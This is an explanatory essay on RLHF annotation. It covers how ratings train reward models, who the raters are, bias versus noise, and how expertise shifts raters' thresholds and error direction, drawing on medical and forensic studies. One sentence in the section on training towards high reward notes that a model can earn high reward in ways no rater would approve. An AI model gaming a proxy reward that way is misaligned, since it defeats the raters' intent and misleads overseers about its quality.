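# How rater expertise changes the direction of errors in human feedback

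## How human ratings become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of an AI model's outputs to change how the model behaves. People called raters score, flag or compare the outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns from these judgments to predict how good a rater would find any given output. The developer then adjusts the first model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. RLHF became widely known through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one part of post-training, the longer process that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

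Some rater errors fall in both directions and cancel out over many items. Others are directional, meaning that the rater's judgments, averaged over many items, are above or below the correct ones. For example, a rater may overstate the danger of harmless answers far more often than they miss a dangerous one. The direction may depend on the rater's experience. A newcomer and a toxicologist could both misjudge an answer about mixing household chemicals, one overestimating the danger and the other underestimating it, but the set-up doesn't determine in advance who would make which error.

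### What raters record

The simplest judgment is a score. Lambert gives a five-point scale on which a 5 is a correct, clear and notably helpful answer, a 3 is an acceptable one, and a 1 is an incorrect or unhelpful one. A rater might give a 3 to a correct but plodding explanation of compound interest. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies are a two-point scale, with users as the raters.

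Raters asked whether an answer is harmful say yes or no. Each rater has a threshold, the level of suspected harm at which they say yes. Two raters can therefore agree on how risky it is to state the lethal dose of a common painkiller, yet only one of them flags the answer. When several raters judge the same output, the reward model can learn from the majority's yes or no, or from the percentage who said yes, as Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

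In a comparison, the rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. For example, a rater shown two drafts of a resignation letter might pick the shorter one. Some interfaces also have the rater mark how much better it is. Lambert reproduces a five-step scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-step scale without ties from Anthropic's early work on its model Claude. Developers often discard this extra detail before training and keep only which answer won.

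Finally, a rater can state a probability, such as a 70% chance that a claim about a harmful drug interaction is true. The pipelines described below do not use stated probabilities, although the mathematics would allow it. For example, an outcome reward model learns from labels of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, but its training formula would also work with a rater's 0.7.

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between answers. Developers can also convert scores into comparisons, for instance by pairing the highest-scored answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scored one. If three answers score 5, 4 and 2, the top answer might be paired with either of the others, and in both cases the reward model learns only that the top answer was rated higher.

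### From comparisons to a reward

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and an answer into a single number, the reward, written r. The training data contain only the raters' choices, not the number each answer deserves, so training requires a rule that connects choices to numbers.

The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests. It assigns each item a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e to the power r gives the form in general use:

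P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so the first answer has the same 73% chance of being preferred whether the rewards are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. A rater who marks every answer one point too low therefore doesn't distort comparisons derived from their own scores, since both answers drop together (as long as neither hits the bottom of the scale). But a rater who favors a feature that only one of the answers has does change the gap.

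Training consists of finding rewards that make the raters' actual choices probable. For each comparison the developer computes a penalty, or loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores A one point higher than B, the loss is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and about 1.31 if the rater chose B. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

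It helps to follow one pair through this. Say 100 raters compare A and B, and 73 choose A. Each choice pushes the gap in its own direction, with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. At a gap of 1, each vote for A pushes the gap up by 0.27 units and each vote for B pushes it down by 0.73. The totals are 73 × 0.27 and 27 × 0.73, both close to 20, so the gap stays where it is. At any smaller gap the votes for A would win, and at any larger one the votes for B. The gap settles at the value that reproduces how often raters chose A. (Real datasets rarely have a hundred raters on one pair. The model has to generalize across pairs that resemble each other.)

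This arithmetic does not depend on why the 73 chose A. They may have recognized that A was more accurate, or liked its confident tone. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the reward more generally as representing whatever aspects of an answer the rater was using, on the kind of answers the rater saw. The data do not fully determine the reward for other kinds of answers.

### Training towards high reward

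Once the reward model is trained, the developer no longer needs a person for every judgment. The language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective" and a model can earn a high score in ways no rater would have approved.

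Some developers don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, a method now widely used, trains the language model directly on the human comparisons, so it can learn the same errors from them.

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This is useful for research because the reward model alone determines which answer is selected. If the reward model favors some feature unrelated to an answer's merit, the selected answers will tend to have that feature, and a larger N gives the reward model more candidates to choose from. A developer who goes on to train the language model on the selected answers is doing rejection sampling, for which Lambert reports 10 to 30 or more answers per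 prompt.

### Who the raters are

Raters have very different backgrounds, and some are not human. Crowd workers, who take on tasks through online platforms, still do some of the rating at leading companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists their work as preference selection (another term for comparison), safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave).

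Other raters are generalists who follow a client's guidelines and work through a data vendor. Lambert describes a process in which the buyer and vendor agree on long instructions full of corner cases, and the ratings then arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. A smaller contract costs around $500,000. The first weeks go largely to calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The raters improve with practice or the instructions improve, and probably both do.

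The market for domain specialists has grown quickly. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) explains why. Chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. A program can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy. AI companies therefore began paying professionals to write down what good work in their field consists of.

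Start-ups such as Surge AI, Turing and Mercor recruit these people, usually as contractors, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and the labs also want doctors and engineers. But advertised rates are a poor guide to the typical job. Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages roughly $133 each a day, which is twenty minutes' pay at the attorney's rate, or about three hours' pay at the $45 an hour that one copywriter saw advertised.

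Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds that raters include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who rate in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Futurism mentions a video editor who captions and rates clips and a car journalist who critiques AI-written news articles. A credential is evidence that a rater knows a field, but not that they have any practice at rating, and the work may not even match the field. The copywriter in 凤凰网's account, who goes by Katya, first joined several hundred people who were writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria for judging them. That project stopped within days. She was then assigned to assess real users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well it followed instructions, and many of those users seemed to be practising their English.

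An individual's error can spread further through written criteria than through direct ratings. If a specialist writes a criterion that is too strict, it affects every answer that a person or model later grades by it, whereas a rater who is too strict affects only the ratings of the items they rate.

AI judges, meaning language models instructed to rate the outputs of other models, are now used alongside all of these people and often far outnumber them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents one case in detail, a family of eight reward models built with the Bradley–Terry formula. Human raters labelled a "gold" set of comparisons under a strict protocol that required them to check facts with a search engine and allowed help from AI models, provided that the human made the final decision. AI judges then labelled a larger "silver" set, with similar gold pairs included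 as examples in the prompt for each new pair. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In a second stage, without human raters, AI judges and the reward models from the first stage filtered tens of millions more. The final training set held 26 million pairs out of a pool of 40 million. Because a relatively small number of human judgments guided the AI judges, a bias in the gold set could in principle spread to millions of pairs that its raters never read.

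Skywork's openness is unusual among developers. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New questions in the 2025 edition may explain part of that fall, but training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. The index covers where a company gets its new human-made data and what instructions it gives the people who make it. Anthropic scored zero on both, and on pay and working conditions, in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. The company replied that it uses internal teams and a variety of outside vendors, and that further details are proprietary. It had published rating instructions in earlier research, but the scorers gave no credit for them because they could not tell whether the instructions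 were still in use. Raters can also be kept from knowing which company they are working for, as Katya was when managers told her only that the work was for "the client".

Reporters have linked Mercor to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is fairly clear that leading companies have bought specialists' work, but not how much of it went into any particular model. Outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's published documents what share of the comparisons behind Claude came from lawyers, crowd workers or AI judges, or whether those groups err in different directions. Evidence on the direction of errors has to come from public datasets and from older fields, such as medicine and exam marking, in which researchers have compared novices with experts. Applying those findings to AI feedback requires a further argument.

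The answers to two practical questions depend on that evidence. If raters tend to err in one direction, does the reward model learn that bias? If a developer mixes junior and senior raters, do their biases cancel out, or do the combined ratings have a bias of their own?

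## When an error has a direction, and when a disagreement is not an error

A rater's error on an item is the score they gave minus the score they should have given, so it is positive if the score was too high and negative if it was too low. An error can have a direction only if the scale is ordered, as it is for danger or quality. Mistaking an Italian sentence for Spanish, for example, is an error with no direction. A directional error also requires a reference standard that determines the score the rater should have given. In AI feedback, this is often the harder requirement to meet.

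### Bias and noise

Suppose that Ruth and Omar each score the danger of four chatbot answers from 1 to 10, and that we have the correct scores.

| Answer about | Correct score | Ruth's score | Ruth's error | Omar's score | Omar's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unblocking a drain | 4 | 7 | +3 | 7 | +3 |
| Storing paint thinner | 6 | 7 | +1 | 5 | −1 |
| Removing mold | 5 | 8 | +3 | 2 | −3 |
| Descaling a kettle | 3 | 4 | +1 | 4 | +1 |

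Their errors are equally large on every answer. Squaring them gives 9, 1, 9 and 1 for both raters, so both have a mean squared error of 5. (Squaring makes distant misses count for much more than near ones, which is why researchers often use it for ordered scales, according to *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026).) But Ruth's errors average +2 and Omar's average 0. Statisticians call the average error the bias. The variance is the average squared distance of the errors from that bias. The two add up to the mean squared error, a standard result that *The risk of bias in denoising methods* (2022) sets out:

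mean squared error = bias² + variance

For Ruth this is 2² + 1 = 5, and for Omar it is 0² + 5 = 5. The formula works because each error is the bias b plus a deviation d, so its square is b² + 2bd + d². The deviations average to zero over all the items, so the middle term does too.

Ruth has a directional error and a little noise, while Omar has only noise. The difference matters once a developer collects more ratings. If 100 raters resembled Omar and erred independently of each other, the mean squared error of their average score would fall to 5/100, or 0.05. With 100 raters like Ruth it would be 2² + 1/100, or 4.01. Averaging removes almost all of the noise and none of the bias. (Four answers are far too few to tell a Ruth from an unlucky Omar, so real studies need many items.)

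Some writers use "noise" more broadly. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein count consistent differences between judges as noise, which they call "level noise". *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies their ideas to radiation oncology. An oncologist who always marks out a larger area for treatment than a colleague would contribute to level noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein are looking at the whole organization, which can be unbiased even if every judge in it is biased, because high and low judges may balance out. For the individual oncologist, the same habit is a directional error. A claim about direction therefore has to specify whether it covers an individual's errors or a group's.

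### A direction can vary from item to item

The simplest directional error is a constant offset, such as an examiner marking everyone one point too low. This offset cancels out when comparing scores from the same rater, as the Bradley–Terry formula showed.

An error can also depend on a feature of the item. Suppose a rater scores accurately but adds a point to any answer with citations. If a fifth of the answers have citations, the rater's average bias is only +0.2, but the extra point decides every comparison between two equally good answers when only one has citations.

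Opposite errors of this kind can cancel in the average. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and an AI judge, GPT-4o, rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with various levels of suicide risk. Overall, GPT-4o was more severe than the clinicians' consensus in 6.6% of ratings and less severe in 6.6%. But it tended to be more severe on whether the chatbot guided the user to human help (13.3% more severe, 5.3% less) and less severe on whether the chatbot kept within the limits of an AI's role (11.8% more severe, 15.8% less). These percentages come from small numbers of conversations (roughly ten against four, and nine against twelve), so they illustrate how errors can cancel but are weak evidence about GPT-4o.

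Finally, an error can be positive at one end of a scale and negative at the other. Cautious raters may bunch their scores towards the middle. Suppose a rater's scores on a five-point danger scale move only half as far from 3 as they should, so that an answer deserving 1 gets 2 and an answer deserving 5 gets 4. The rater still ranks answers correctly, but the gaps between scores are too small. The sign of the average error depends on which answers the rater sees. If 80 answers deserve a 1 and 20 deserve a 5, the average error is +0.6. If the proportions are reversed, it is −0.6. A study that gave mostly harmless answers to novices and mostly dangerous ones to experts could therefore find opposite biases in the two groups even if both scored answers in the same way.

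The same arithmetic works for yes-or-no flags if a false alarm counts as +1 and a miss as −1. A rater who gets 10 out of 100 answers wrong has a bias of +0.10 if all ten are false alarms and 0 if half are misses. Their accuracy is 90% in both cases.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Yang and Wang (2026) used a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* to test how much this can matter. They generated 10,000 imaginary patients, some on a new antibiotic and some on an older drug. They set the new drug's true effect on the log odds of a bad reaction to 1.0, which means it multiplies a patient's odds of a reaction by about 2.7. Three simulated AI raters then labelled each patient's records for reactions, and Yang and Wang estimated the drug's effect from each rater's labels. The percentages of recorded reactions in the table are approximate and follow from the formula and the error rates.

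| Rater's errors | Accuracy | Recorded reactions, new drug | Recorded reactions, older drug | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 30% | 1.0 (true value) |
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 50% | 36% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% of others | 93.6% | 38% | 30% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% of others | 93.8% | 49% | 21% | 1.43 |

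The two more accurate raters produced the two worst estimates. One made the new drug look much safer than it was, and the other made it look more dangerous. Both counted too few reactions overall, but the distribution of their misses distorted the result.

The random rater's errors matter too, because they shrink the difference between the two drugs. A random flip can only turn a yes into a no or a no into a yes, so it lowers the labels for true reactions and raises them for true non-reactions. The error therefore changes sign along the scale. In this respect, yes-or-no labels differ from Omar's scores.

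Yang and Wang chose the simulation's error rates, so it shows what can happen but not how often. They also reanalyzed a real trial of a literacy program with 5,494 children. The program's estimated effect was 0.44 using essay scores from trained human graders, and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 using scores from eight AI models. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44.

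None of this involved a reward model, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on who applies the labels or what they describe, so we can replace the new drug with a confident tone and the reactions with false claims. A rater who misses false claims mainly in confident answers will make confidence look like a sign of accuracy, even if that rater seldom errs.

### What a score can be wrong about

Yang and Wang knew the true labels because they had generated them. Outside a simulation, the most convincing reference standard is usually an outcome, such as whether a patient had a reaction. AI developers seldom have outcome data. A rater who flags an answer about stopping an antidepressant never learns whether the user stopped, or what happened next. Measurements are easier to get, but they can check only parts of an answer. A laboratory can establish the toxic dose of a painkiller, but not whether telling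 that user the dose was wise.

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out that nobody would need raters if the correct label were available for every item. Developers therefore tend to check raters on a small subset with trusted labels and hope that the subset is representative.

Written criteria are a more practical standard. A rater who departs from them is wrong by the rules, although the rules may be bad. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects, then classified the causes of faulty labels into five groups. They reserved the word "error" for cases in which the rater did not follow the instructions. In the other four groups, the instructions are ambiguous, the item contains too little information, the answer depends on personal values, or the wrong kind of person is rating. Retraining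 the rater would help only when the rater did not follow the instructions. This definition of error is narrower than the one based on bias. A rater who faithfully applies a guideline that overstates the danger of every cleaning product makes no error under Harvey and colleagues' definition, but their ratings would show a clear directional error when compared with the number of people actually harmed.

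Many projects fall back on expert consensus as the reference standard, which is circular when the aim is to find out how experts and novices err. Suppose novices give a set of answers an average danger score of 60 out of 100 and experts give it 50. If the experts' scores are the standard, the novices err high by 10 and the experts have no error by definition. If the true average is 60, the novices are right and the experts err low by 10. If it is 55, each group is off by 5, in opposite directions. The ratings alone show only that the groups differ by 10. Comparing the ratings with actual outcomes would solve the problem, and so might using a panel with better information, such as pathologists who examine the tissue after radiologists have judged the scan. A second panel of experts would not solve it if it shared the first panel's bias.

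Bentley and colleagues assigned each simulated user a level of suicide risk, and clinicians judged the level from the conversation. Most judgments matched, but of the 59 that did not, 53 were lower than the assigned level. The clinicians underestimated the risk in those 53 cases if the assigned level is the standard. Bentley and colleagues instead take the clinicians' reading as the standard, which means the simulated users did not convey the risk they were supposed to have. Nothing in the ratings favors one interpretation over the other.

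Changing the standard for what counts as an error can reverse a finding. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analyzed 500 pairs of sentences that four raters had labelled for whether one sentence followed from the other. Two months later, the same raters reviewed the labels, including their own. Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of an error when the standard was the raters' consensus, but about a third lower odds when it was each rater's own later verdict. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues used the pattern of labels to decide which pairs were ambiguous. Still, a rater who disagrees with the majority on an ambiguous item may have a reading that they will defend two months later.

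### Whose standard counts

Even an excellent standard is irrelevant if the developer wanted something else from the raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, which differ in whether a rater can be wrong.

In the *extension* model, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every output. The reference standard is what the designers would have decided, and they can overrule a rater. OpenAI's researchers described their work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they screened prospective raters partly by agreement with their own rankings. If the designers like bluntness, a rater who marks down blunt answers is making a directional error in this model.

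In the *evidence* model, raters supply information that the designers lack. That information may be about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, in which case both raters and designers can be wrong. If it is instead about a community's views, such as whether people find a joke offensive, a rater who honestly reports being offended has made no error, even if nobody else agrees. But the pool of raters can still be biased. If 40% of the raters and 20% of the public find the joke offensive, the ratings overstate how many people are offended, even though each rater reported accurately.

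In the *authority* model, a representative group decides how the system should behave, somewhat as a legislature would. Coyne suggests this model for politically contested choices, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The group's decision settles the matter, so it cannot be too high or too low. Members can still misread a question, and their view of harmfulness has to be reasonable, but their answers are not held to any other standard.

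Real instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne objects that a rater could take this to mean applying company policy, their own values or the community's. Two raters may therefore disagree only because they interpreted the instruction differently.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

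A study of mental-health advice shows how hard it can be to separate error from disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses that four AI models gave to fictional users. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, with a written description of each level on the screen.

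The raters agreed very little. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. Values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor, and here they ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Disagreement was high on suicide and self-harm, with mean absolute deviations of 0.598 points for suicide and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although their figure for hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602.

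The largest gap between average scores was on boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot stated its limitations and advised professional help. Rater A averaged 3.82 and Rater C averaged 2.13, a gap of 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Rater C scored 332 of the 360 responses as a 2. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance, was −0.203.

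A constant offset between the psychiatrists' scores can make alpha negative, even if they didn't rank the responses in opposite orders. If A gave every response a 4 and C gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, though neither had ranked any response above another. The ICC for boundaries was low but positive, which suggests that the psychiatrists' orderings agreed slightly. They differed mainly in how high a score they thought the responses deserved.

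C was not simply a severe rater, though. On the severity and likelihood of harm, C gave the highest averages of the three, 4.73 and 4.78. Jafari and colleagues interpret these as ratings of *more* harm, and therefore as further evidence of C's strictness. But in the rubric printed in their appendix, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C followed the descriptions on the screen, C considered the responses the least harmful of the three raters and also the worst at stating their limits. That would be a leaning that depends on the quality in question. It doesn't line up with experience either. A, the most lenient overall, had 4 years of clinical experience and C had 8, while B, in between, had 13. (Three people could not establish such a pattern in any case.)

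Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and concluded that the three were applying different clinical philosophies. A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. B cared whether it would keep a distressed person engaged and willing to seek help. C emphasized cultural context and wanted the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. B remarked, "There's no blood test for a good response." On this view, the gap between their scores is a disagreement about values, and averaging the scores produces a standard that none of the three holds. The researchers doubt that more training would help, since it might only teach the psychiatrists to conform.

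This is persuasive evidence of what the psychiatrists valued, but they also had written criteria. For boundaries, a 4 requires a "clear role statement" and, when warranted, a recommendation to seek professional care. Psychiatrist A told the interviewers that a response was appropriate if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Psychiatrist C noticed that very few responses contained an explicit reminder. If C is right, many of A's 170 scores of 4 were probably too high by the rubric, whatever the merits of A's philosophy. Under the extension model, that is a directional error. C's scores are open to question too, because the rubric describes a 2 as both lacking a disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. A response that lacks a disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits none of the levels well. That part of the gap comes from ambiguity in the instructions,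 not from an error by either psychiatrist.

Some of the disagreement may also be noise. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found someone who had rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a separate dataset of harm ratings, they found that the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Inconsistent raters can therefore also lean in one direction. Part of this link may arise because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Without a reference standard, either group could be the one in error.

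There is also some evidence that more specific criteria would have helped the psychiatrists agree. The six clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study reached an alpha of 0.77 using a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. They also received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. The comparison is imperfect because they rated whole conversations and all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric and employs the researchers. Even so, the six clinicians almost certainly had some differences of philosophy, and the specific form probably kept some of those differences out of the scores. Closer agreement does not make the scores correct, and because both studies used fictional users, there are no outcomes to show whether either panel was too strict or too lenient.

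## What counts as expertise, and how it could change the direction of an error

A rater's expertise can mean domain knowledge, practice at rating, seniority (rank or years in a profession), or guideline training (instruction in one project's rules for scoring or flagging). A pharmacist who has never rated a chatbot's answer might count as an expert because of domain knowledge, and a contractor who has rated fifty thousand answers might count as one because of practice. These kinds of expertise often occur together, but a pharmacist who qualified thirty years ago may know less about a new drug than one who qualified last year, and a rater can learn a project's guidelines in an afternoon without knowing any pharmacology.

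### Who gets called an expert

Studies define expertise differently. In the preference dataset MultiPref, an expert is someone with a graduate degree in the relevant domain, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). In *MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025), a dataset of harmful videos, the experts were ten communication students trained on a list of harms. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), they were writers with a Master of Fine Arts. The experts in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) had worked for 15 to 30 years as professional copy-editors and writers. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the required qualification depends on the task: a degree for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for prompts in other languages.

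Some projects combine several kinds of expertise. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-language models, required its experts to have relevant education, professional practice and familiarity with language models, so any of the three could explain a gap between them and other raters. A gap would be easier to interpret in *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, because both groups knew the language. Its ordinary raters had to pass a fluency test, and its experts had to pass a 30-minute language interview. The experts also received close, repeated training and gave feedback on the guidelines, so if they scored answers differently, guideline training would be a more likely cause than knowledge of the language.

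Different measures of expertise can point in opposite directions, even within one group of people, so the choice of measure matters. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008), 28 Spanish radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. Thirty came from women with biopsy-confirmed cancer and 170 from women who were still free of it two years later. Seven of the radiologists were trainees or seldom read mammograms. They flagged 84% of the cancers, almost the same as the 85% flagged by the 21 routine readers, but they also flagged 44% of the healthy women, compared with 34%. If a false alarm counts as +1 and a miss as −1, the seven had a bias of +0.35 and the routine readers +0.27, so both groups erred high, and the less practiced group did so more.

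Among the routine readers, the pattern depended on what the researchers counted as experience:

| Routine readers | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aged over 45 | 81% | 32% |
| Aged under 45 | 90% | 42% |
| Over a quarter of working day on breast radiology | 86% | 35% |
| Under a quarter | 78% | 30% |

Experience made radiologists less inclined to flag mammograms when it was measured by age, but more inclined when it was measured by specialization. The number of mammograms they read per year made no clear difference. When Molins and colleagues adjusted for all the measures together, false alarms still differed by age and specialization, but the differences in cancers found were no longer statistically significant.

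### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1940s and 1950s, and one of its early uses was in studying radar operators. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies it to people who label posts as bullying or harassment. On seeing a post, the rater accumulates evidence that it breaks the rules, and flags it if the evidence exceeds their threshold. Two numbers describe the rater. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the rater's average evidence for harmful items and for harmless ones, in units of the spread within each group. The position of the threshold, written c, is its distance from the midpoint between those averages. (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the share of true cases found, which depends on both.) *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

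d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of harmful items that the rater flags, and FA is the share of harmless items that they flag. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A rater who flags 84% of harmful items and 16% of harmless ones therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A positive c means the rater is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means they flag readily.

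Experience could change either number. Here are four imaginary raters who each judge 100 answers, 10 of them harmful:

| Rater | d′ | c | False alarms | Misses | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 1 | 0 | 27.8 | 3.1 | +24.7 |
| Newcomer who learns to tell answers apart | 2 | 0 | 14.3 | 1.6 | +12.7 |
| Newcomer who fears missing harm | 1 | −0.5 | 45.0 | 1.6 | +43.4 |
| Newcomer who fears false accusations | 1 | +1.5 | 2.0 | 8.4 | −6.4 |

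Greater sensitivity halves the net error without any change in c. A fear of missing harm nearly doubles the net error, and a strong enough fear of false accusations reverses its sign. Harmless answers outnumber harmful ones nine to one here, so equal error rates produce many more false alarms than misses, and the ratings are biased even when c is 0.

Fingerprint examiners decide whether two prints came from the same person, and training seems to change their threshold for declaring a match before it improves their accuracy. *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* (Thompson, Tangen and Searston, 2014) compared novices, trainees and qualified examiners. New trainees, after a five-week course or six months' experience, were no better than novices at telling matching prints from similar non-matching ones, but they were more reluctant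 to declare a match. Trainees with an average of 3.5 years' experience were about as accurate as qualified examiners with an average of 17.5. If the same thing happens with AI feedback, a short training course could change how much raters flag before it improves their judgment. Raters might become more willing to flag, though, because safety guidelines may put more stress on missed harm, whereas a fingerprint examiner's worst error is to incriminate an innocent person.

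Some apparent changes in threshold come from how researchers measure it. In *Holistic processing of fingerprints by expert forensic examiners*, experts looked more conservative than novices on a measure based only on the false-alarm rate, but not on a second measure. The researchers concluded that the experts looked conservative mainly because they had higher sensitivity. The first two raters in the table differ in the same way. The second rater needs more evidence than the first before flagging a harmless answer, but only because harmful and harmless answers look further apart to the second rater.

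A low threshold can also be a sensible response to poor information. In *The role of diagnostic skill*, published by Microeconomic Insights, David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu summarize their study of pneumonia diagnoses from 5.5 million chest X-rays. They estimate that the average radiologist treated a missed case as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. A radiologist with those priorities should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds 1/(1 + 6.71), or about 13%. Less skilled radiologists are unsure about more patients, so more of their patients can exceed that cutoff. The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. A lower threshold alone would have reduced their misses, so they probably had less skill as well.

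Less skill can lead to more flags or fewer. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and all raters use the same cost ratio, which leads them to flag any answer they think is more than 13% likely to be harmful. Signal detection theory predicts that a rater with a sensitivity (d′) of 3 will flag 7.5% of answers, and one with a d′ of 2 will flag 9.5%. At a d′ of 1, the rater will flag 7.3%, and at 0.5 only 1.1%, because evidence that weak almost never gives the rater reason to put the chance of harm above 13%. The first three raters therefore flag too many answers, and the last flags too few. Predicting the direction of the error this way requires knowing the rater's sensitivity, the cost ratio and the share of harmful answers.

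### Estimates that shrink towards the middle

When raters give probabilities instead of flags, weak information can produce a directional error without any preference for one mistake over the other. Imagine a rater whose stated probability is a mixture of the true one and an uninformative 50%:

reported = 0.9 × true + 0.1 × 0.5

A true probability of 2% becomes 6.8%, and 98% becomes 93.2%. The rater overstates everything below 50% and understates everything above it.

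Random noise could be enough to produce this rule. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) model a person who estimates a probability by recalling past cases and counting those in which the event happened, but misreads each memory with a small probability d. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is P + d − 2dP. With d at 5%, this is the formula above. For instance, a rater might recall 100 answers, 2 of which contained a false claim. On average, they correctly count 1.9 of those 2 and wrongly count 4.9 of the other 98, for a total of 6.8 instead of 2. The total is too high because there are far more accurate answers to misread.

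In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) tested whether people's doubts predict this kind of shrinkage. Across their experiments, more than 3,000 people valued lotteries, updated probabilities from evidence and made economic forecasts, and stated how sure they were of their answers. The less sure they were, the more their stated probabilities shrank towards 50%. Making the lottery and updating problems more complicated increased both the doubt and the shrinkage, so the pattern isn't only a difference between cautious and confident people.

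None of the participants rated AI outputs, but if novice raters have weaker information than experts, we would expect them to overstate the danger when harm is rare and understate it when harm is common.
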